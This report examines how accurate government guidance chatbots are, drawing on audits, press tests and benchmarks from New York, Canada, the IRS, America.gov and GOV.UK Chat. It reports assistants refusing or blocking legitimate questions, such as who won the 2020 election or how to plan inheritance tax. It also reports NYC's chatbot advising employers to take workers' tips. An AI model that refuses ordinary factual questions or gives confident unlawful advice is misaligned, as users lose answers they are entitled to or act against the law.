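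Without a simplified answer, people would often get no answer. Cauble notes that by the end of May 2025, IRS programs involved in tax filing had lost 17% to 19% of their staff, and that more than 110 taxpayer assistance centres had to close. Very few people could work out from the tax code whether they need to file a return after living in the country for part of a year. Osofsky calls automated tools "a great way" to answer such basic questions.

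Human advisers simplify the law too. In Cauble's survey of 143 professional tax preparers, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website before she raised the agency's publications. An older study of returns claiming the earned income tax credit found that the IRS changed the credit on 51% of self-prepared returns. For paid preparers, the figure ranged from 45% for accountants and lawyers to 72% for enrolled agents, who are federally licensed tax specialists. The comparison is not quite fair, because people with complicated cases may be more likely to pay for help, but paying for help doesn't guarantee a correct return.

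Even Blank and Osofsky's summary of the rule on artificial teeth leaves out the definition of a cosmetic procedure, so it reads as if ordinary dentures qualify only after an injury, a disease or a congenital abnormality.

A fuller text does not always help either. In one of Cauble's test cases, about a prize, the tool left out details in the publication that did not affect the person's tax but that readers could mistake for something important.

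This defence works well for short answers but less well for unconditional ones. A decision tree can cover an exception without giving everyone more to read. "Was the work only to improve your appearance?" takes one click to answer, and so would a question about pregnancy in Westmark. The officials' finding that people skip long texts is a reason to put the exception in a question instead of a paragraph of warnings.

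This works less well when the answer depends on a legal judgement, such as whether a scholarship pays for services. Cauble suggests that the IRS reconsider whether to cover such topics. But if a topic is left out, someone who finds no official answer will probably ask a chatbot that the government neither wrote nor checked. In *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, Zelenak searched the Interactive Tax Assistant in April 2025 for the minimum payment that a business had to report to the IRS on a Form 1099. The tool had no answer, while Google and the free version of ChatGPT both gave the correct figure of $600.

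### What changes when a model writes the answer

Blank and Osofsky's 2025 book reported that no US federal agency was using generative AI to write such guidance or had said it was trying to. Agencies feared hallucinated answers. Zelenak thought they also feared public humiliation, and that the chance of a federal agency offering such a chatbot with the technology of the time was "practically nil". The British government has accepted those risks with GOV.UK Chat.

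Generative assistants undermine the officials' main argument for accuracy, which was that someone had approved every sentence. Cauble points out that the IRS can foresee every combination of clicks in its decision tree and the answer each one produces. It could not do that with a generative assistant. Lawyers would have to test samples of answers, including answers to unusual cases like Ana's, instead of clearing the text beforehand. A satisfaction survey would be an even poorer substitute for checking accuracy than it is now.

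Unlike Emma and the Interactive Tax Assistant, a generative assistant could also pursue questions that no designer had thought of. If Ana mentions her baby while asking about her raise, it could connect the two and look for an exception. It could ask the swimmer's parents what happens to the scholarship after an injury.

Blank and Osofsky were doubtful in *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, citing research in which legal search tools using retrieval-augmented generation still hallucinated a substantial amount of the time, though less often than general-purpose chatbots. But that research used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. Still, better models won't necessarily eliminate simplexity, especially if they are instructed to be brief and friendly and the agency rewards user satisfaction.

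Wallace would rather give generative AI to the IRS's human staff. Tax professionals who call its special hotline wait on hold for five to seven minutes at a time while an employee consults the agency's manual, and a model could shorten the search. The employee could still ask follow-up questions and notice unusual cases. But this would do little for people who can't get through on the phone, unless the time saved let staff answer many more calls.

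## Audits and test questions put to working systems

Blank and Osofsky's interviews showed that officials trusted their tools, but did not show whether that trust was justified. Testing this directly means asking a tool questions and comparing its answers with the law. Journalists have done this with generative assistants in New York and Washington, and government auditors have done it with scripted assistants at the Canadian and US tax agencies. Most of these tests were small, and the testers chose their questions in different ways, so the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the four systems.

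### Unlawful answers in New York

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a generative AI assistant to help business owners check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. In 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions about subjects such as housing and pay.

Several of the chatbot's answers would have led businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, one answer would have had employers take a cut of workers' tips. Another suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The chatbot also told users they could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law against it. It couldn't state the minimum wage.

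Ana's case involved an obscure exception, but almost any café owner has to know the rules on tips, cash and the minimum wage. The errors would therefore have affected the people the city built the tool for.

Many of the people at risk would never have used the chatbot. Take a waiter who makes $150 a night in tips, five nights a week. If her employer reads in the chatbot's answer that he may keep a fifth, and does so, she loses $150 a week, and she may well assume that he has checked the rules. Her legal position is better than Ana's in one respect, because her claim is against the employer and doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer. But she can't bring that claim until she finds out that he broke the law.

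Mayor Eric Adams defended the project and promised that the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His administration improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. It also added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. This warning seems to conflict with the tool's purpose, since questions such as "Do I have to accept cash?" ask for legal advice.

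Once the city had started correcting answers, the published questions were no longer much use as a test, because a developer can add an instruction about tips, vouchers and cash in an afternoon. The chatbot would then answer those three questions correctly, even if its answers about overtime were as bad as before. Readers who tried their own questions after the first report found that the chatbot still gave wrong answers.

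In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He put its cost at about half a million dollars, roughly 0.004% of the $12 billion budget gap he was trying to close, and conceded that the saving would not make much difference. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot offline and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

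The chatbot's closure adds little to the evidence on its accuracy, because a member of Mamdani's transition team got the idea of closing it from the newsrooms' reporting. The newsrooms gave examples of wrong answers but no accuracy rate, and a persistent reporter could probably collect a few such examples from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time. The tests did show that the city had released a tool for businesses without making sure it could answer some of the first questions a business would ask.

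### Six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency had a scripted assistant named Charlie. As part of a 2025 audit of the agency's call centres, federal auditors asked Charlie six questions, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools answered five of the six correctly.

With only six questions, a chatbot that was right half the time would score two or lower about one time in three, through luck in which questions came up. The gap between Charlie and the public tools is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the public tools got everything right that Charlie did, plus three more, the systems differed on only three questions. When two equally good systems differ on three questions, one of them will be right on all three a quarter of the time, as often as three tossed coins all land the same way.

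The public tools were still probably better, since a language model can attempt questions that Charlie has no stored answer for. But four failures by Charlie might be less harmful than four by a language model. Someone who gets an irrelevant stored answer can usually tell and look elsewhere, while a language model's answer is more likely to address the question and be wrong.

The agency followed Charlie with a generative version, and the old score doesn't apply to it. Testing the new version properly would take more work. The auditors could ask Charlie each question once, because the same input leads to the same stored text. A generative assistant can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, or when the wording changes, so a tester has to ask several times.

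In their larger test, for the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's human staff between February and May 2025. They asked general questions that didn't require access to anyone's account, and judged the accuracy and completeness of each answer separately.

| Subject of the call | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
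|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The result for individual taxes is terrible, even allowing for sampling error. If about a third of the calls were on that subject and the auditors' questions were typical, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 29%. But the questions may not have been typical. People mostly phone about their own accounts, and staff may handle those calls better than general questions about tax law.

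The completeness column matters more for someone like Ana. On benefits, at least 23 of every 100 answers were accurate but incomplete, so about two in five accurate answers left something out. An auditor who checked only for accuracy would have counted these as successes.

The Auditor General of Canada found that a likely reason for the poor results was that accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's total performance score. Blank and Osofsky found that US agencies similarly neglected accuracy when they evaluated their chatbots.

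### Clicking and typing at the IRS

Since December 2021, the IRS has run a scripted chatbot, separate from the Interactive Tax Assistant, for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tested the chatbot in March 2025 and reported the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

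The auditors first clicked through 206 routes, each running from the opening menu to the closing survey. They found responses that needed improvement on 29 of them (14%). Some led to a broken link, and another provided a form to download but no instructions for filling it in.

They then typed 53 terms into the search box, and 44 of them (83%) went unrecognised or got an inadequate response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu. Some terms produced computer code, and others sent the user to a web page to do further research.

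This contrast shows that a scripted assistant is weak at handling typed questions, because its designers can write an answer for every button but can't choose what people type. Ana might get a good answer by clicking "family benefit" and a useless one by typing "baby". A single overall score would have hidden this difference, and would have depended mostly on how many routes and search terms the auditors happened to try.

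TIGTA counted insufficient responses, so neither figure is a rate of false statements. Omitting instructions is very different from falsely telling a restaurant owner that he can keep tips. The auditors don't explain how they picked the 53 terms. If they chose terms they suspected would fail, ordinary users may do better than 17%.

The Spanish version had no search box, so its users couldn't type questions. They may not have lost much, because the English search worked badly, but the gap in service would widen if the IRS repaired only the English search. The agency said it had fixed the broken links and inadequate responses and had asked its supplier to add a Spanish search box.

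The chatbot contained one plainly false statement. At the end of a session, it asked whether the information had been helpful, then thanked the user and added, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." IRS officials admitted to the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. No one loses a benefit because of this error, but it disproves the official's view that agency-approved text could never be inaccurate.

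### What the IRS's own records were worth

The chatbot can transfer users to an employee for a live text chat. TIGTA examined the IRS's statistical reports on these chats for February 2023 to December 2024. One report showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allowed no more than three. Employees had probably forgotten to close finished chats, which the system left open for up to four hours.

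Each chat should have had one code showing how it ended, but there were 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew about the mismatch but had not looked into it. The auditors found that some employees entered several codes for one chat and others entered none.

Even clean data would have been hard to interpret, because the IRS counted a chat as resolved if the employee referred the person to another part of the agency. Under that generous definition, 46% of chats were resolved. The IRS also left out people who gave up before an employee answered, which raises the share to about 58% and can make the service look better when people give up sooner.

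Despite these problems, an internal IRS document credited chatbots with reducing demand for telephone help, and the agency made live chat permanent in June 2025. The chatbots may have reduced calls by answering people's questions, but people may instead have given up on getting an answer, and the IRS had no data to distinguish the two. The agency agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, including one to set performance standards for the chat tools.

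### Answers that changed overnight

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a generative assistant for the whole federal government, which Zelenak had thought very unlikely. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and covers benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. Its language models are Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

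Dr Céline Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, tested the America.gov chatbot within about a day of its launch. She reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that she asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and that it got some right and some wrong. One would expect trouble on these subjects. The health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, who said on launch day that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

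The site's promise to answer only from official sources does not protect users if a department has rewritten a page for political reasons. Gounder's test was useful because a doctor could judge the answers against medical evidence as well as the pages they cited.

The chatbot's political answers got more attention. On the first day, it answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which President Trump claims to have won. It also answered that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found the first-day answers generally evidence-based, even when official records contradicted the administration.

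The next morning, the chatbot had stopped giving many of these answers. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that when she asked at about 9:15 who had won the 2020 election, it refused to provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave similar refusals when she asked about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, but one in Arkansas still got the election result. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering her again.

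There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a model could answer a borderline political question one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok might also differ on which questions are too political. And America.gov can store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours. If the model refuses a question one time in ten and the site stores one of those refusals, everyone who asks the same question while it is stored may get the refusal, which could make a chance result look deliberate.

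That explanation works less well for three questions at once. If each question had an independent one-in-ten chance of being refused, Lotz would see all three refused on only one morning in a thousand. A common cause is more likely, such as a new instruction to the models, or one of the two models being stricter and handling all her questions by chance. An instruction added overnight and withdrawn after the publicity would also fit the facts.

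The evidence does not establish the claim by Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, that the chatbot "was censored" within hours. The Straits Times reported that on the day of the refusals, the chatbot was still correcting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, which a censor would be unlikely to leave in place. But nobody outside the government could rule out censorship, because the White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the instructions.

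### Neutrality and control

Refusing to answer is the neutral choice for an official chatbot on many questions. A tool for finding forms and benefits should not tell people which party has the better tax policy. But the winner of an election is a matter of public record, and a chatbot that refuses to name the winner because it classes the question as "political commentary" treats a settled fact as an opinion.

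A fairly simple check is to ask the chatbot who won the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2024 as well as 2020. If it refuses every time, its designers have limited its job narrowly and applied the limit evenly, but if it refuses only for 2020, the limit reflects the president's grievance about that election.

Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because people will look for answers elsewhere. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that commercial chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. An official assistant that draws on election records should be able to get the facts right more often.

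Governments have always controlled what official publications say, and an elected government is entitled to change its guidance, but the change is harder to see when a chatbot gives the guidance. Anyone with an old copy of a department's web page can compare it with the new version, whereas a change to a language model's hidden instructions may alter thousands of answers while every web page stays the same. The reporters noticed only because they had screenshots from the day before and colleagues in other states.

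Ordinary questions about benefits would get far less scrutiny. Anyone who read an early Robodebt letter could see that it lacked a helpline number. But if Westmark instructed its chatbot not to mention appeals unless someone asked, each answer might be accurate, and Ana would have no way of knowing what was left out. To find the omission, an ombudsman would need to see the chatbot's instructions, and America.gov's chatbot declined to share its instructions when Lotz's newsroom asked.

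The stakes will rise if the site develops as planned. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* that Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it. From early 2027, people should be able to complete applications and renewals there, including Medicare enrollment. All the tests of America.gov described here come from its first two days, when it only provided information, so they are a poor guide to how it answers now, let alone how it will handle an application.

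### What each kind of test can find

The New York reporters and Gounder looked for errors where an error would matter. This approach is the quickest way to find a serious problem, and one unlawful answer about tips is enough to prove that the problem exists, but this approach can't measure how often users encounter it.

To measure that, a tester needs a random sample of the questions people really ask, and none of these tests used one. The Canadian calls come closest, because the auditors put a fair number of questions to staff under realistic conditions, but the auditors wrote the questions themselves. Benchmarks can use far more questions, though these may not be the ones users ask either.

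Random samples can also mislead, because good results on ordinary questions can hide poor results on exceptions. If Westmark's assistant gets 10,000 questions a week, 500 of them involving an exception like Ana's, it might answer 95% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 20% of the exceptional ones. Its overall accuracy would be about 91%, and an official could publish that figure in good faith while 400 people a week got a wrong answer about an exception.

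A random sample of 100 questions would probably contain about five of the exceptional ones, too few to reveal much. An error that affects one user in 100 will not appear in more than a third of such samples. A tester who asked 50 questions about exceptions could expect around 40 wrong answers, enough to make the problem obvious. But a headline saying that the assistant is wrong 80% of the time would be as misleading as the official's 91%.

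The sensible course is to do both and report the results separately. TIGTA did something like this when it separated the menu routes from the search terms.

An agency's records can show what no outside tester can, such as how many people gave up waiting or came back with the same question. They are also the only way to find out how many people received a particular wrong answer. But as the IRS audit shows, someone has to check that the records are right, since codes such as "resolved" may reflect what the agency would like to count more than what happened to the user. Records also tend to miss people who got a confident wrong answer, believed it and left, because they look the same in the data as satisfied customers.

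### Compared with the person on the phone

Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, but switching it off might not have helped its users. Judging by the audit, if they had all phoned about their individual taxes instead, about one in six would have got an accurate answer. Many would have struggled to reach anyone. In the 2024–25 financial year, only 18% of callers got through to an agent within 15 minutes, and by June 2025 the figure was 5%. The auditors' own calls took 50 minutes on average, mostly spent waiting.

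The comparison is rough, because two out of six is a small sample and the questions may not have been equally hard. A proper comparison would put the same questions to the chatbot and the staff in the same month. Nobody published one for New York, so it is impossible to say whether business owners who phoned the city in 2024 would have got better advice about tips.

People and software also go wrong in different ways, so error rates alone would not settle the choice between them. Human agents differ, so it can be worth calling again. If each call had an independent 17% chance of an accurate answer, three calls would give a 43% chance of hearing it at least once, though the caller would then have to work out which agent was right. A scripted assistant repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks, but once someone spots it, a single correction fixes it for all later users, which is far faster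 than retraining several thousand agents.

A good agent can also ask Ana whether she has had a baby recently, but the completeness scores for Canada's benefits line suggest that agents often don't ask such questions.

An agency can justify choosing a chatbot that does better than its poorly performing staff, but a bad chatbot is still unacceptable. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises callers complete, accurate, clear and timely information, and both Charlie and the call centre fell well short of that on individual taxes. If the agency had compared Charlie only with its own staff, it could have called the 33% result a success.

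## Benchmarks and pilots: how often answers are right

The Canadian auditors put only six questions to Charlie, too few for a reliable score. With a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed method of scoring, researchers can put thousands of questions to a dozen models. Researchers published two large benchmarks on government information in 2026, and the British government reported how often its own generative assistant, GOV.UK Chat, gave accurate answers. The best results were 0.87, 78% and 90%, which can't be compared directly because each measures something different.

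### Turning gov.uk into test questions

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built a question-and-answer set called CitizenQuery-UK from 2,781 pages of the British government's website. They gave a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, each page along with the age, income, education and region of an imaginary person. The model wrote a question that this person might ask and answered it using only the page. The researchers modelled the questions' phrasing on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, because questions written by language models tend to be stiff and full of keywords. They generated nine question-and-answer pairs per page and removed the faulty ones, which left 22,066 pairs.

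Qwen's answer then serves as the answer key. A web page often sets out different conditions for different people, and scoring against the key rather than the whole page means the software doesn't have to work out which ones apply. But Qwen had to work that out when it wrote the answer, so any exception it missed is also missing from the key.

Scoring takes three steps. First, a small program looks for responses in which the model declined to answer. A response with a disclaimer still counts as an answer, but one that only corrects a mistaken assumption in the question counts as declining, even though the correction may be what the person needs. Next, another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each remaining response into separate claims, so "Apply online within 30 days" becomes one claim about the method and one about the deadline. Llama then compares each claim with the facts in the answer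 key and marks it supported or unsupported.

### How a misleading answer can get the better score

The score, F1@K, combines precision, which falls when an answer contains unsupported claims, and recall, which falls when it contains too few supported ones. K is the number of facts in the answer key.

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Recall = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if that is lower
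- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key for Ana's question has five facts: Westmark pays the benefit monthly, it ends when income rises above $2,100, it continues for 12 months after a pregnancy, people must report a raise, and they can report it online.

One assistant gives an answer with eight claims. Six are supported, including the pregnancy exception. There are six rather than five because the answer splits one of the five facts into two claims. The other two claims are wrong details about the benefits office's opening hours. Precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Recall is 6 ÷ 5, which the formula caps at 1. The score is 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75, or 0.857.

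Another assistant makes four claims, all supported, but omits the exception. Its precision is 1, its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and its score is 2 × 1 × 0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.889. This answer would cost Ana five months of payments, but it scores higher than the one that would have saved them because the formula weights every fact equally.

Recall also depends on how many claims are supported, not on which facts they match. If the second assistant stated the income limit twice in different words and Llama counted two claims, the answer would have five supported claims and a perfect score of 1, even though it still left out the exception. Majithia and colleagues found that Llama rarely produced overlapping claims, so this may not happen often.

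A gap in the answer key causes the opposite problem. Suppose Qwen wrote the key from a page that didn't mention the pregnancy exception, because Westmark explains it elsewhere. An assistant that gave all five facts in the key and correctly added the exception would have one of its six claims marked "unsupported", and its score would fall from 1 to 0.909.

### Scores, spread and length

Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models without a search tool, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four versions of ChatGPT answered a sample of 500. Mean scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.873. The table shows five of the models; "extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond those in the answer key.

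| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Declined | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT's answers had a mean score of 0.81, but half of them scored 0.956 or more, so some of the others must have scored very badly. A model that scored 0.96 on five questions out of six and zero on the sixth would have a mean of 0.80 and a similar spread. Someone who had received several excellent answers would have little reason to expect a bad one.

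The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detects refusals wrongly flags about 0.67% of valid answers as refusals, so most of the refusal rates in the table could consist largely of these errors.

The researchers repeated the test after showing each model three sample answers. Six models responded with fewer claims, and five of those six scored worse. Llama's extra claims, for example, fell from 8.4 to 5.0, and its mean score fell from 0.842 to 0.797. Making a chatbot's answers brief may therefore make them somewhat less accurate, although the scores are not reliable enough to confirm this.

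One reason for doubt is the answer key. Three people checked 100 of the 22,066 pairs, or fewer than one in 200. In a pair that the researchers published as a sample, an employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund asks how to get the money from HMRC. According to the answer key, it normally arrives within three weeks but can take up to ten days with bank details. Ten days is less than three weeks, so Qwen must have garbled something, and a model that gave the correct times could lose marks. (The imaginary employer is also a girl under 18.)

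The researchers told Qwen to ask only about definite information, with no "may" or "might". This makes scoring easier but leaves out unsettled law, such as whether a business degree is tax-deductible. The answer key also goes out of date as gov.uk changes. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research body that co-led the project, has released the code and plans to refresh the questions regularly.

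The choice of judge is a further weakness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored its own answers as well as those of the other models. Its answers received a higher mean score than ChatGPT 5.2's, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may have been biased towards Llama's own answers. They compared 100 of the judge's outputs with human judgements and reported strong agreement, but did not give an agreement rate.

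The results for Claude suggest that the judge may also have been too lenient. For an answer key with ten facts, Claude's typical answer would have had about 27 claims, and at least 23 of them would have needed support from those ten facts to reach Claude's median score. Some claims may have repeated a fact or split it into smaller pieces, but the judge could also have accepted plausible claims that weren't in the key.

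### Models that can search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a search tool on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia.

Three experts chose 576 official pages, with equal numbers for each country, each level of government and each of four subjects: public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions with eight options each, one or more of which could be right. Two researchers checked every question against its page and kept only those they both accepted. This makes the answer key much more trustworthy than CitizenQuery-UK's.

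One question is how to get an Australian criminal history check. The two correct options are applying through an accredited body and applying through a police agency. A model that picks only one of them gets no credit. An answer that left out Ana's exception would also get no credit, if the exception were one of the options.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.28% of the questions correctly, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 45.45%. On a sample of 150 questions, five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.33%.

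The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and knew they were taking part in a test. A tired parent looking up a benefit on a phone might do much worse. The gap of about 15 percentage points shows that people who searched carefully could find answers the models missed, but it doesn't show that most people would do better without a chatbot.

The models did worse on local rules, averaging 56.7% on local questions, compared with 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 65.6% on federal ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because local pages are scarcer in the models' training data. But GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 points worse. A city therefore can't assume that a model with a good federal score will answer questions about its parking rules correctly.

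Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeatedly put 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, the same mistake as telling Ana that Eastmark's six-month limit applies to her. Some also gave outdated information as current.

When Liu and colleagues ran 410 of their questions three times, each model's total varied by at most 3.4 points. Individual answers can change even when the total doesn't, since a model that gets only question A right in one run and only question B right in the next has the same score both times.

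Letting the models run their own searches raised accuracy by ten points on average. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 searched for almost every question and still came last, so searching more often did not guarantee a good score. When the researchers instead ran one search per question and gave the models the top three results, accuracy rose by less than one point over no search. The larger gain seems to have come from letting the models rephrase their searches and try again.

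### Finding out where an answer failed

Liu and colleagues sorted every wrong answer into one of four types:

- Search bypass: the model answered from memory without searching.
- Retrieval failure: it searched but did not find the page on which the question was based.
- Grounding failure: it found the page but still answered wrongly.
- Comprehension failure: it answered wrongly even when the researchers gave it the page.

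To separate them, the researchers asked the question again with search switched off and the correct page in the prompt. If the model was still wrong, they recorded a comprehension failure. If it was right, they checked the log of its first attempt. Suppose a model first tells Ana that her benefit has ended, but answers correctly once it has Westmark's page. If the log contains no search, the error was a search bypass. If the model searched but found only Eastmark's page, the error was a retrieval failure. If the model had found Westmark's page, the error was a grounding failure.

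Averaged across the ten models, search bypass accounted for 34.5% of failures and retrieval failure for 37.6%, for a total of 72.1% that the researchers attribute to retrieval. Comprehension accounted for only 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model, which leaves roughly a quarter for grounding.

These figures probably make reading look easier than it is. In the second attempt, the model received only the relevant page, so it no longer had to pick it out from others. The researchers also wrote every question so that a single page would answer it. In practice, Ana might need to combine a page on income limits with another on pregnancy, and a model that found both could still fail to connect them.

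The label "retrieval failure" can also be wrong, because the researchers looked for only one web address in the log. If a model found the same rule on another official page and misread it, they would still have recorded a retrieval failure.

One comprehension failure shows the limits of multiple choice. The question was when a child at secondary school can still qualify for Australia's childcare subsidy. According to the official page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated these conditions correctly but then ticked "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" instead of "13 years of age or under". A parent who read its whole explanation would have learned the rule, including the need for supervision, which the options in the answer key don't mention.

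All ten models date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released stronger ones. No newer scores seem to be available. Current models may well have narrowed the gap with the volunteers, so the 78% is a better measure of chatbots in early 2026 than of today's.

### How GOV.UK Chat works

A government that runs its own assistant can control which sources it uses. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the system draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the collection at about 100,000 of the site's more than 700,000 pages in October 2025. The software splits the collection into roughly 700,000 passages and keeps the headings with each one, so that a passage headed "Exceptions" stays linked to the right benefit.

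The software first rejects any question that contains personal data, such as an email address or card number. A language model then classifies each remaining message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. The search ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, and gives extra weight to certain types of document and to current content. The weight on current content should reduce the risk of retrieving last year's income limit. The system also receives a new copy of each page whenever a department publishes or updates it.

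Anthropic's Claude model writes the answer and links to the pages it used. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the assistant can give a partial answer. A final automated check then blocks replies that break the rules on tone, quality or advice, but no official reads an answer before the user does.

The last check can frustrate people with reasonable questions. A Which? journalist asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant refused twice, then blocked its own third reply because it might be unclear or misleading, or might count as professional advice.

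The team set six criteria for improving the system:

- groundedness, or sticking to the passages it found;
- relevance and answer rate, which includes handling out-of-scope questions properly;
- factual accuracy, judged against GOV.UK;
- factual completeness, or including all the necessary details;
- reliability, or consistent performance and answers;
- reputational safety, or avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content.

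Completeness is the most useful of the six criteria for Ana. But an answer that repeats a mistake from an official page could still meet all six, and none of them measures how much a mistake would harm the person who acts on it.

### What counts as accurate

The team ran two public pilots, which, unlike either benchmark, used questions from real users. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and staff scored 1,084 of the answers by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

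The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it "meets all the standards of published content". The team says an "inaccurate" answer often covers some parts of the question but not others. So the 90% seems to be the share of answers that pass as a whole, and an incomplete answer can fail even if every sentence in it is true. This standard is stricter and more useful than counting true sentences.

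It is still unclear how strictly the assessors apply it. When Which? asked about tax on rent, the assistant correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free but did not mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord with £12,000 in rent and £4,000 in allowable expenses who claimed both would report £1,000 too little profit and, at a tax rate of 20%, underpay by £200. Assessors might disagree about whether the answer needed to mention this choice.

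The 90% also comes from a mixture of expert assessment and automated tools. The Government Digital Service doesn't say how the two were combined or which sample produced the figure. It is also unclear whether the questions behind the 76% and the 90% were equally difficult. The improvement is probably real, since the team changed the search, the instructions and the models between tests, but its exact size is uncertain.

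The answer rate, which is how often the assistant gives any answer, was 88% for questions within its scope. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the team let the assistant ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. That may not help Ana, because her question, "My income is $2,300, do I still get family benefit?", is clear. To help her, the assistant must recognise that a fact is missing and ask whether she has had a baby.

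The government released the assistant quietly to app users on 26 March 2026 and launched it nationally on 14 May. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the first weeks, and performance matched the recent pilot. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch.

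The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers", which seems inconsistent with the app's own warnings. It also suggested that users ask "What free childcare am I entitled to?", although the tool is not meant to give advice and answering that question means applying the rules to one person.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 questions

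Suppose people ask 10,000 questions within the assistant's scope, and the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions it answers. At an answer rate of 88%, it answers 8,800 questions and leaves 1,200 unanswered. Of the 8,800 answers, 7,920 are accurate and 880 are not. About 79% of all the questions therefore get an accurate answer, although the press and public are more likely to remember the 90% figure.

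At the earlier accuracy of 76%, 2,112 of the same 8,800 answers would have been inaccurate. The improvement therefore prevents more than 1,200 inaccurate answers for every 10,000 questions.

Sampling error affects these numbers only modestly. If the 90% came from about 1,200 answers to typical questions, chance alone could put the true rate between roughly 88% and 92%, which would mean between about 700 and 1,050 inaccurate answers. That number could shift further if assessors were inconsistent or pilot users asked easier questions than the general public.

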